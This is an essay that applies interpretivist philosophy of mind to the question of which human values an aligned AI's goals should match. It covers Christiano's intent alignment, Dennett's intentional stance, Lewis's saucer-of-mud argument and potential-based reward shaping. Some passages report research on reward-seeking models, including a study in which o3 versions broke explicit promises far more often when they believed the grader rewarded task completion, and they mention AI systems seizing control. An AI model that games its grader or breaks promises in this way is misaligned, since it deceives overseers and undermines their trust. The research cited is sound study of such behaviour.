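# Interpretivism about human values and what AI alignment then matches

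## Aligned goals, human values and the two sides of the match

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems do, or aim at, what people want of them. Many definitions say that a system is aligned when its goals match the values of the people it serves. Interpretivism, a view from the philosophy of mind, holds that an agent has a belief, goal or value when a correct interpretation of the agent, based on what it does and in what circumstances, would attribute that belief, goal or value to it. Philosophers have applied this idea to machines since at least the 1970s, and it seems natural there, since many people doubt that a machine has goals in any deeper sense. But interpretivists apply it to people too. On their view, a person's values depend on interpretation as much as a machine's goals do, which makes it less clear what the machine's goals are supposed to match.

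### Behaviour and motive

Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that the word names a relation, so a definition has to specify what must agree with what. They find three rival answers in the literature. Some researchers want an AI's measurable behaviour to agree with its developers' intentions. Others judge deployed systems, in their social setting, against an outside moral standard. A third group worries about what a very capable future system would optimise for, and wants that to be something other than taking control.

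The relevant distinction is between behavioural definitions, on which a system is aligned if it does what people intend, and motivational definitions, on which it is aligned if it is trying to do what they want. The two usually agree on whether a system is aligned, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, produced a case where they disagree.

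The team, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, studied models that act on what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that cares about the grader behaves the same as one that cares about the developers. To distinguish the two, the team took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of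 the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A tester who has only the 9% copy would find that it nearly always keeps its word. If that is what people intend, the copy is close to aligned under a behavioural definition but not under a motivational one, because it is honest only while it holds a certain belief about the grader.

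A defender of behavioural definitions can answer that "behaviour" should include everything the model would do under other beliefs and in other circumstances, which would make the difference a behavioural one. This is a fair answer, and Højmark and colleagues themselves measure reward-seeking as the sensitivity of behaviour to beliefs, without claiming to have located a motive inside the network. But nobody can test all of those conditions, and some of the most important ones are too dangerous to test. The central difficulty, according to Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is that a developer cannot safely find out whether a powerful system would turn down a real chance to seize control by giving it one. A claim about motives is useful because it also covers untested cases. For example, Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob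 has never had the chance.

Behaviour can also look worse than the motive behind it. Großmann (2026) observes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, while a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

### Christiano's definition and the apples

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed an influential motivational definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He repeated the definition in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, by then calling it "intent alignment".

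Christiano had in mind a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that their employer would mind it. Knowing more would make the assistant better but not, in his sense, more aligned. In his example, an AI buys apples for its operator because it believes she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. The AI bought the wrong fruit, but Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wants.

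He explained the verdict by saying that he meant his definition de dicto, not de re. In the philosophy of language, these terms distinguish two readings of a sentence about what someone believes or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* illustrates them with the philosopher W. V. Quine's example, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph simply believes there are spies (de dicto), or that there is a particular person he believes is a spy (de re).

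Wanting works the same way. Pross, in *On Reporting Attitudes*, uses a textbook case in which Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's. Adrian may want a particular jacket he saw in a shop window, without knowing that Malte has one like it, or any jacket like Malte's may do. In logical notation, the difference is whether the description "like Malte's" falls outside or inside the scope of "wants".

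For an AI, A, and its operator, H, the two readings of "A is trying to get H what she wants" come out as follows:

- De dicto: A aims that (for some x, H wants x and A brings H x).
- De re: for some x, H wants x and A aims that (A brings H x).

In the apple story, the de dicto sentence is true and the de re sentence is false, since she wants oranges and the AI is not aiming at oranges. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a machine fetches oranges only because its training happened to reward that, and its operator happens to want some. The machine aims at what she wants, but its aim doesn't depend on her wanting it. If she stops wanting oranges, it will keep bringing them, whereas the AI that bought apples would change its order as soon as it learned of its mistake.

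Christiano thought the de re reading was defensible. He preferred the other reading because the de re one brings in many more problems, which he considered less urgent and likely to need different techniques. (He later regretted using a definition to rank research problems.) Critics answered that a narrow definition treats finding out what people value as a matter of the AI's competence, and that this work may be both hard and urgent. Christiano also did not think his own definition was precise. He wrote that it was unclear how to apply a word like "trying" to an AI system, and even less clear how to define "what H wants". When commenters pressed him, he said he meant some idealisation of H's wants that is hard to define.

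### A relation with two places

Motivational alignment, then, has the form

Aligned(G_A, V_H)

where G_A stands for the AI's goals and V_H for the values of its principal. A principal is a person whose wishes or values an AI system has the job of serving. The word comes from the economics of delegation, in which a principal has an agent act on her behalf, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) builds a whole definition of value alignment on that framework.

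On the de re reading, the relation holds when G_A and V_H have the same content, meaning that she values a thing and the AI aims at that same thing. On the de dicto reading, V_H appears inside G_A, because the AI's goal is to promote her values, whatever they turn out to be. Both readings require her to value something. If she valued nothing, there would be no content for the AI's goals to share, and "whatever she values" would refer to nothing.

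Most of the doubt in the literature is about the AI's side of the match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a common definition of alignment on which an AI's goals, values and behaviour must all be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It reports that current research in effect deals only with behaviour, because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

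*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains the difficulty using the triad of beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. We are fairly sure of a dog's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so its response to unattended food is good evidence of what it believes. With a language model, we are unsure of both the drives and the beliefs. Many attributions of beliefs, goals and values might therefore predict the model's behaviour equally well, and there may be no truth about which of them is right.

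Other philosophical work is more supportive of the view that AI systems have beliefs, desires or agency. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretivist theory predicts that language agents (AI agents built around a language model) have beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that when it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one.

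Arguments like these question the machine's goals and usually treat people and animals as the clear case for comparison. Some alignment researchers also raise doubts about the human side. Bengio and colleagues mention the unsolved problem of defining a user's true goals when her preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete. Großmann goes further and separates three problems: choosing which human values to aim at, finding out what people actually want, and coping with values that change, sometimes because AI systems have changed them.

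These problems are serious, but most of them presuppose that each person has values. Two people's values can conflict only if each person has some. A person whose values drift over the years still has values at each moment, and calling the evidence about her values incomplete assumes that she has some. Only the remark about constructed preferences comes close to the interpretivist's doubt about whether one person, at one moment, has determinate values before anyone interprets her.

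The evidence about people is also not as different from the evidence about machines as the contrast suggests. Carlsmith notes that much of what we know about human psychology comes from behaviour. People have some fallible insight into their own minds, but no very useful way to identify a motive by examining a brain directly.

### Values, and what makes an attribution true

Philosophers commonly sort attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones by their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes. A belief ought to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit a desire. Someone who wrongly believes there is milk in the fridge should change her mind, while someone who wants milk in the fridge should buy some.

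Preferences and values both belong on the desire side. A preference is a ranking of options, such as oranges over apples. A value is a broader and more lasting concern, such as a person's health or honesty, and she may use it to criticise her own preferences. For example, a smoker can prefer to have a cigarette now and still value her health. Rationality here means how well a person's choices serve her values, given what she believes. A smoker who values her health above the pleasure of smoking makes a mistake when she lights a cigarette, while one who cares more about the pleasure does not. Formal results on inferring values from behaviour depend on cases like this, in which the same behaviour fits different combinations of values and rationality.

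Realism about values is the view that whether the first smoker puts her health first is a fact about her, which holds whether or not anyone interprets her. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) compares realism about beliefs to the way people think about a virus. Someone either has the infection or doesn't, and an observer can only make better or worse guesses. On the opposing view, which he calls interpretationism, asking whether someone has a belief is more like asking whether she has style or talent, and a sensible answer begins with "it all depends on what you're interested in". Dennett adds that stating either view this bluntly is unfair to any serious theorist.

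Byrne gives a more careful version in *Interpretivism*, which attributes to Dennett and Donald Davidson the bold conjecture that the best judgement of someone's beliefs and desires, made under ideal conditions, must match the truth about them. An ideal interpreter could therefore discover exactly what a person believes and wants. The conjecture does not let an observer assign whatever values she likes, because the interpretation has to be correct, and theories of interpretation differ over what correctness requires.

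### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's own version begins with prediction. He describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

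Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act on them. For example, they might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows that doing so would eventually lose it a rook, which it wants to keep. Dennett similarly says that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Many readers find this implausible. *AI Wellbeing* reports the usual defence, that a system really has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

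Dennett applies the intentional stance to people as well as to machines and animals. In his view, any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense, and people are believers for the same reason. The interpreter attributes to people, as to any other system, the desires they ought to have. For people these start with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and anyone who attributes a bizarre or self-destructive desire must support it with a special story. The interpreter also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence demands. So she makes substantial assumptions before the person has done anything, including assumptions about what is sensible to want. Dennett still insists that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, though he holds that only someone who adopts the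 stance and sees how well it predicts can detect it.

Researchers who doubt that AI systems have goals often rely on the intentional stance to interpret G_A, the AI's goals, in Aligned(G_A, V_H), but treat V_H, the principal's values, as plain facts about her. Dennett's account of the intentional stance applies to humans too. If human values are also attributed through interpretation, what does an aligned AI match?

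## What it means for a person's values to depend on interpretation

Interpretivism about values is easy to confuse with claims that its defenders reject, for example that values are hard to know, or that they are useful fictions. An exact statement helps to keep them apart. Byrne gives one for belief and intends it to cover desire too. Extended to values, it reads:

- A person values v if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute to her the value v.

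The ideal interpreter is an idealised human being. Interpretivists hold that the statement is true a priori, so anyone who thinks carefully about what valuing is could see that it is true without checking how well observers do. The statement would be trivial if the interpreter knew from the start what the person values, or if she were infallible about values by definition. Byrne therefore requires her to work the values out from other evidence. She may use the person's movements and surroundings, and anything else that people ordinarily treat as evidence, including sweating and reddening ears.

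A realist, who thinks values are merely hard to know, and an interpretivist can agree that observers often get a person's values wrong, since real observers are inattentive and badly informed. They disagree about whether an attentive, fully informed observer could also be wrong. A realist can suppose that a man values his reputation above his children's lives even though no possible evidence would show it, while an interpretivist thinks there could be no such man.

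Interpretivists also don't have to treat values as fictions. Mölder, in *Belief*, distinguishes several ways of doubting everyday talk about the mind. A fictionalist accepts that such talk is true or false but denies that people use it to represent facts. A non-cognitivist denies that it is true or false, and an eliminativist thinks that people use it to try to describe minds but fail. Mölder, an interpretivist himself, holds that beliefs exist and that attributions of belief can be true, though he doubts that beliefs form a natural kind. People can easily mistake something that depends on judgement for a fiction, and according to Byrne, Dennett did so when writing about the felt qualities of experience.

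Interpretivism also doesn't imply that each observer may attribute whatever values he likes. Byrne compares it with an account of morality on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an idealised impartial observer would judge it good. On that account, someone from another society who disagrees with the impartial observer is mistaken. Likewise, an observer who disagrees with the ideal interpreter about what a person values is mistaken. The interpreter's verdicts also can't vary independently of the person. Byrne argues that she would surely not read two people differently if they were physically identical and lived in physically identical surroundings. If her verdicts are always correct, two such people have the same values.

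### From behaviour to values

For Dennett, the best interpretation of a person is the most predictive one, and she believes or wants something if that belief or desire is part of it. Take the smoker who says she values her health. Suppose an interpreter who attributes this value to her can predict that she will book a clinic appointment and throw away her cigarettes every January, while an interpreter who attributes only a love of smoking can't. Then, by Dennett's test, she values her health, and no further fact about her could show the attribution to be wrong.

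Davidson starts earlier, with a "radical interpreter" who doesn't yet understand the person's language. This interpreter is like a visitor to a strange country who can note which sounds people make in which circumstances but doesn't know what they mean. Suppose the visitor sees a woman at a fruit stall say "dapa", take the apple the stallholder hands her, and eat it. Perhaps "dapa" means apple and she wanted an apple. Or perhaps it means orange, she wanted an orange, and she has mistaken the apple for one. The visitor could work out what she wants if he knew what she means and believes, or what she means if he knew what she wants and believes. He knows none of these, so he has to work out all three together.

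To do so, he needs an assumption about what people are like. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes Davidson's assumption as a norm of intelligibility: a person believes whatever the most charitable interpretation would attribute to her, where the most charitable interpretation is the one that makes most sense of her as a rational agent. By this standard, it is a poor interpretation to say that the woman can't tell apples from oranges, unless she goes on to make similar mistakes. Dennett also needs to assume rationality, but he values the assumption because it yields good predictions. Davidson thought the emphasis on prediction was something of a distraction.

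### Why fit with behaviour is not enough

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis takes up the same problem in conversation with Davidson, imagining an attempt to find out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means. Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis's mature answer uses two kinds of principle. Principles of fit connect mental states to their causes and effects. For example, a state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up. Similarly, a person's beliefs and desires should typically lead her to do what would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Principles of humanity restrict which beliefs and desires it is sensible to attribute to someone.

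The second kind may look unnecessary, since one might expect a bizarre interpretation to make false predictions sooner or later. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proves that in a simple model it need not. An interpretation in this model consists of two functions. C gives a probability to each possible world, meaning each complete way that things might be, and V gives each world a number for how desirable the person finds it. After she receives evidence E, the expected value of an act is

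Σ C(w | E and act) × V(w),

summed over all worlds w. The interpretation fits her if, whatever evidence she receives, she does something with an expected value at least as high as that of any alternative.

Lewis calls two worlds equivalent when they are alike in all the person's evidence and all her behaviour. Equivalent worlds can still differ in things she never observes. Since her evidence never distinguishes them, an interpreter can swap their probabilities and values without changing how well the interpretation fits her behaviour.

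An absurd desire shows what such a swap can do. *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis 1994) uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, saying that a "bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". A bedrock craving is a desire for the thing itself, not for anything it might lead to. Imagine a woman deciding whether to give money to feed a child in a distant village. She will never go there, and the charity will send her the same letter of thanks whatever happens to the child. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only four worlds and the money doesn't matter to her.

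| What she does | What happens in the village | Ordinary probability, given the act | Ordinary value | Probability after the swap | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Child fed, no mud | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gives | Child hungry, saucer of mud | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Does not give | Child fed, no mud | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Does not give | Child hungry, saucer of mud | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |

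On the ordinary interpretation, she wants the child to be fed and thinks her money will probably achieve it. Giving has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and not giving has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so she gives.

The interpreter now swaps the numbers between the two worlds in which she gives, and between the two in which she doesn't. The expected values are still 9 and 2, so she still gives. But on this interpretation she doesn't care about the child. She wants a saucer of mud to exist in a village she will never see, and she believes donating to a hunger charity is the best way to get one there.

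The absurd desire fits only because an absurd belief compensates for it. If the interpreter attributed the desire for mud but kept the ordinary beliefs, giving would have an expected value of 1 and not giving would have 8, so she ought to keep her money. Asking her what she wants wouldn't settle the matter either, because her answer is also behaviour, and all her behaviour is the same in equivalent worlds.

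Lewis admits that his model leaves out a lot, including intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical ability. He conjectures that a more realistic model would allow the same trick. If he is right and fit is the only constraint, a person's values are radically indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes the ordinary interpretation right and the mud interpretation wrong.

The principles of humanity are there to prevent this. They direct an interpreter towards attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the person's life, and they limit

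- which basic desires she can have, which counts against the craving for mud;
- which hypotheses she finds plausible before she has any evidence, which counts against the belief that hunger charities deliver mud;
- how contrived the content of her beliefs and desires can be.

Lewis illustrates contrived content with a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

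These limits are only presumptions. Lewis illustrates this with "quaddition", which is the same as addition for small numbers but gives 5 when any of the numbers is large enough. Someone doing sums intends to add by default, even if nothing in her past behaviour excludes quadding. To intend to quadd, she would have to go out of her way, for example by deciding that it would be fun to tease the philosophers. Likewise, a person has a strange value only if something about her supports it and is hard to fit with the ordinary interpretation.

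The mud interpretation fails, then, because of an assumption about what it makes sense to want. Few people will object to the assumption in this case, but it can do more than exclude mud. In his 1974 paper, Lewis suggested that there must be a common system of basic values that would yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. When the evidence fits more than one interpretation, an interpreter who follows this suggestion will conclude that Karl shares her basic values. She could be seriously wrong if Karl's society cares about honour in a way that hers does not.

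Lewis's saucer of mud isn't an argument for interpretivism, though philosophers often class him as an interpretivist. Byrne says he certainly wasn't one, and Lewis called himself a robust realist about beliefs and desires. He thought they were inner states that cause behaviour, and he used fit and humanity to say what those states are about. Elliott illustrates the difference with Lewis's own case of Karl, who counts as wanting fame because he is in a state that typically works as a desire for fame in human beings, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not attribute that desire to him. A realist of this kind needs principles of humanity as much as an interpretivist does.

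### Whose interpretation counts?

Interpretivists disagree about who sets the standard for a correct attribution. Imagine a nurse who turns down a better job abroad and stays near her parents. Her relatives and her psychologist know the same things about how she behaves. Her relatives, whose culture prizes duty to one's parents, say she values that duty most, while her psychologist says she values her parents' approval most.

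If the standard is an ideal interpreter, the psychologist or the relatives, or both, are normally wrong about the nurse. Davidson insists that there is a correct answer to whether someone has a given attitude. Dennett would ask which description predicts more. The psychologist's account does better if the nurse would leave as soon as her parents approved of the move, and the relatives' account does better if she would stay anyway because her mother is frail. But Dennett allows that two interpretations could predict equally well and still disagree, as in his example of the rival interpreters Brown and Jones.

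But there may be more than one way to idealise an interpreter. Byrne describes Dennett's ideal interpreter as an invisible onlooker who follows the practices people already use to interpret each other, but never misapplies them or loses concentration. If the nurse's relatives and her psychologist use different practices, they might disagree even if each applied their own perfectly. Byrne does not pursue such cases because he assumes, for simplicity, that there is no indeterminacy.

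Mölder rejects the ideal interpreter because ordinary people could never meet her standard. According to a review of his book *Mind Ascribed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds instead that a person has a mental state when it is "canonically ascribable" to her. An ascription is canonical when it coheres nearly as well as possible with the public evidence and needs no revision. The evidence includes the person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other ascribable attitudes. People with ordinary abilities can make canonical ascriptions when they do as well as those abilities allow. They can all be mistaken about what someone wants, but what she wants does not depend on any deeply hidden fact.

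For Mölder, the disagreement over the nurse is a reason to look for further evidence and revise one of the ascriptions. He gives people default authority about their own attitudes, so if the nurse says without prompting that she stays out of duty, her statement stands unless something defeats it. He also doesn't require an interpreter to make her as rational as possible. The reviewer illustrates this with a shopper who picks a tasty cheese from the right-hand side of a display. Following Davidson's principles, we would be inclined to say that she chose it for its taste. But people tend to favour things on their right, and experiments might show that half of such shoppers leave the tasty cheese behind when it is somewhere else. Mölder can take that possibility seriously, and he could likewise accept that the nurse's values conflict.

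Curry objects that Mölder never specifies which community's ordinary interpreters count. The choice of community could decide the answer in the nurse's case, since her relatives and her psychologist may each be good interpreters by their own communities' standards.

Curry's own answer is that an attribution is true or false relative to the interpreter's model. He imagines a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday but admits at bible study to having doubts about Easter. The deacon takes these doubts at face value and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest thinks that taking part in church life is the surest sign of belief, and concludes that she does. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, and differ only in which pattern of dispositions they identify with the belief. Curry holds that both may be right, since she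 believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not relative to the deacon's.

Curry argues only about belief. If the same holds for values, the nurse values duty most in relation to her relatives' model and approval most in relation to the psychologist's, and neither description is truer than the other. Observers still can't attribute whatever values they like. The relatives would be wrong by their own standard if she lacked the dispositions they identify with a sense of duty, such as being ready to help her parents when nobody will find out. Each side could also recognize that the other's attribution is correct by the other's model.

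Curry cites research suggesting that cultures teach children to understand beliefs in different ways, and that people within one culture interpret the same behaviour differently. He also points out that people attribute beliefs for many purposes, such as predicting, judging and regulating one another. This is good evidence that people use several standards, but weaker evidence that no standard is privileged, because Davidson or Dennett could reply that some of these interpreters are making mistakes. Curry expects most differences to be small, since imitation, teaching and social pressure make people's models similar. The problem may affect values more than beliefs, because people so often attribute values to praise or blame someone.

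### Does interpretation presuppose a mind?

A realist can object that only a mind can interpret someone. To attribute a value to the nurse, an interpreter must have beliefs about her. If having a belief also consists in being correctly interpretable as having it, the interpreter's beliefs require a second interpreter, whose beliefs require a third. Either this regress never ends, or some mind has its attitudes independently of interpretation. In the second case, the realist can ask why the same could not be true of the nurse's mind.

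Byrne discusses a related regress that starts from an example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars makes a brainless human body behave exactly as a person would. Suppose that whether the body has a mind depended on whether thinking Martians controlled it. An interpreter would first need to know whether the Martians think. But they might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and she could never reach a verdict. Byrne answers that the Martians are irrelevant. If someone shrank the computer and put it inside the body's skull, our opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same. This answer addresses the regress in the interpreter's evidence but doesn't explain her own beliefs.

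One reply is that nobody has to interpret the nurse for her to have values. Byrne's statement is about what an interpreter would attribute if there were one, and for Mölder a state has to be ascribable, whether or not anyone ascribes it. The nurse would still have values if she were the last person alive. So the interpretivist doesn't need an endless series of real interpreters, though the account still relies on the idea of someone having beliefs.

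Davidson can accept that reliance because he thinks that thought and interpretation arise together. In what he calls triangulation, two people respond to the same objects and to each other, and each makes sense of the other. Neither needs a fully formed mind before the other starts to develop one. He must therefore deny that creatures that don't communicate can think, which many people will find hard to accept about animals and infants.

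Byrne suggests a more modest reading of interpretivism, on which the facts about a person's values and the ideal interpreter's verdicts necessarily match, but neither is more basic, so no regress begins. This reading gives up part of the view, since it doesn't say what a person's attitudes consist in, and a realist who thinks values are fully discoverable could agree that the two match.

The objection is most serious for an interpretivist who hopes to explain how minds arise from things without minds, because an explanation that begins with an interpreter already presupposes a mind. Lewis took on that kind of task when he asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes and wants. On the modest reading, the nurse's values still can't go beyond what an ideal interpreter would attribute to her, so where that interpreter would find no determinate answer about what she values,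 there is none for an AI's goals to match.

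## Harmless and serious disagreements between interpretations

When two people disagree about what someone values, one of their attributions may be true even though they lack the evidence to tell which (underdetermination). It is also possible that no fact makes either attribution the true one (indeterminacy), in which case more evidence won't settle the disagreement.

The evidence does not settle whether the nurse who turned down a job abroad cares most about duty or about approval as long as nobody knows whether she would leave if her parents approved of the move. Her parents could find out by giving their blessing and seeing what she does. But if both accounts fit everything she does and everything she would do in any other circumstances, a realist can still say that one of them is true. For an interpretivist, what she values most is indeterminate if the rules of correct interpretation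 favour neither account.

### Quine's translators

The distinction matters most in W. V. Quine's work on translation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes in detail. Quine imagines a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" and tests this by pointing to other rabbits and an owl and asking "Gavagai?" A second translator runs the same tests but writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Both translators get the same result from every test, because wherever there is a rabbit there is an undetached part of one.

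The translators might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But first they have to translate the speaker's words for "is the same as", and the second translator can take them to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Each translator can keep their translation of "gavagai" by adjusting how they translate other words.

Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is just underdetermination. Physical theories also go beyond the evidence for them, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine agreed up to a point, but he replied that two translators could accept the same complete physical theory and still disagree about the translation. He held that if the physical facts don't settle a question, there is no fact of the matter, so he concluded that neither translation is the correct one.

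Quine's argument depends on which physical facts count. He allowed only the speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences, and anyone who thinks that facts about the speaker's brain could favour "rabbit" will side with Chomsky. Quine still thought that translators should carry on, and they have a good practical reason to choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

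Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but thought this harmless. In *What Is Present to the Mind*, he compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. Someone who says the air is at 32° Fahrenheit doesn't contradict someone who says it is at 0° Celsius, and nobody infers that temperature is unreal. People use numbers to keep track of how temperatures are related, and many sets of numbers will do. According to Davidson, an interpreter uses her own sentences to keep track of another person's thoughts in much the same way.

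His example is an interpreter who takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true on this interpretation, as long as the interpreter sticks to one method. If she combines the odd reading of "Rome" with the usual reading of "is a city in Italy", she will interpret a true sentence as false, just as someone who hears "32 degrees" and assumes the wrong scale will get the temperature wrong.

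Davidson also accepts a kind of indeterminacy in which the choice of interpretation changes which statements are true. He often calls things green that other people call blue. Perhaps he is wrong about their colour, or perhaps he uses the words a little differently, and there may be no way to decide. A similar choice can arise with values. Suppose a soldier says he values loyalty, and he calls it loyal to carry out any order at all. Either he values loyalty and is mistaken about what it requires, or he values obedience and calls it "loyalty". Only someone who accepts the first interpretation would see a mistake to correct.

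The philosopher Piers Rawling doubts that the temperature analogy supports Davidson's view, because no fixed rule converts one interpretation into another as it does with temperature scales. Two interpretations can even differ in how many attitudes they contain. One interpreter may explain a movement as a signal, which involves a set of beliefs and intentions, while another explains it as a scratch. Only the person's dispositions to behave stay the same across all acceptable interpretations, and Rawling thinks this makes beliefs look like mere posits.

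Davidson called the analogy imperfect for a different reason. People can agree on the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they must already be interpreting each other to agree on what their sentences mean.

Rawling's objection suggests a test for disagreements about a person's values. If a rule converts one description of her values into another without changing any of her choices, there is good reason to think the disagreement is harmless. Decision theory and machine learning both have exact examples of such rules.

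### Different numbers, same choices

Suppose a woman's utilities, the numbers that represent how much she wants each outcome, are 0 for no fruit, 5 for an apple and 10 for an orange. Another interpreter assigns 32, 41 and 50. These are the same three points in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, and the rule is

v = 1.8u + 32.

Now suppose she can choose between an apple for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of an orange and a 40% chance of nothing. On the first scale, the apple is worth 5 and the gamble 0.6 × 10 = 6. On the second, the apple is worth 41 and the gamble 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 32 = 42.8. She takes the gamble either way. The two scales agree about every other gamble too. Because probabilities add up to 1, a gamble's expected value on the second scale is always 1.8 times its expected value on the first, plus 32, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can't change the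 order of the options.

With utilities of 0, 8 and 10, she also prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to nothing. But the apple is now worth 8 and the gamble only 6, so she would keep the apple. No rule of the permitted kind turns 0, 5, 10 into 0, 8, 10, so the two interpreters disagree about something real.

A less obvious change is possible when choices come in sequence. In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by reward, a reward function gives a number to each step, and the best course of action collects the largest total. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a trainer can add to every step the amount

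F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which courses of action are best. Here s is the state before the step, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. The function Φ, called the potential, can give each state any number.

For example, suppose a woman can take the bus to her office or walk there through a park. Let the potential be 2 at home, 20 in the park and 0 at the office, where the journey ends.

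| Step | Original reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 17 |
| Park to office | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Home to office by bus | 9 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 7 |

With the original rewards, walking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the bus 9. With the new ones, walking is worth 17 + 0.9 × (−10) = 8 and the bus 7. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of her home. The park's potential adds to her total when she enters and takes the same amount away when she leaves, so only the potential of her starting point is left, and that doesn't depend on her route.

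But the two columns are very different as claims about what she values. In the first she quite likes the park and is glad to reach the office, while in the second she loves reaching the park and hates going on to work. Leaving the park is still better than staying in the second case, because the formula also lowers the value of staying. If each moment there was originally worth 0, it is now worth 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and staying forever adds up to −20, which is worse than the −10 for leaving.

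An assistant can use either column to plan her route, but it can't treat them as equivalent if it also has to decide whether to commiserate with her when she gets to work. Even for planning her route, the columns are equivalent only if she plans ahead. If she looked only at the next step, she would take the bus with the original rewards (9 against 1) and walk with the new ones (17 against 7). So whether a difference is harmless depends partly on how rational the interpreter takes her to be.

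Rewards that don't come from a potential can change behaviour badly, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known training failures to them. In one case, a system learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward for ever.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls Davidson's temperature analogy flawed and replaces it with one about patterns and noise. He prints black bars made of dots and scatters random dots over them. One could reproduce the picture exactly by listing all 900 dots, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is usually shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

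The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise, while Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise and ends up with a more complicated pattern. If they bet on what comes next, Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones works out his bets more easily and can place more of them, so both can get rich.

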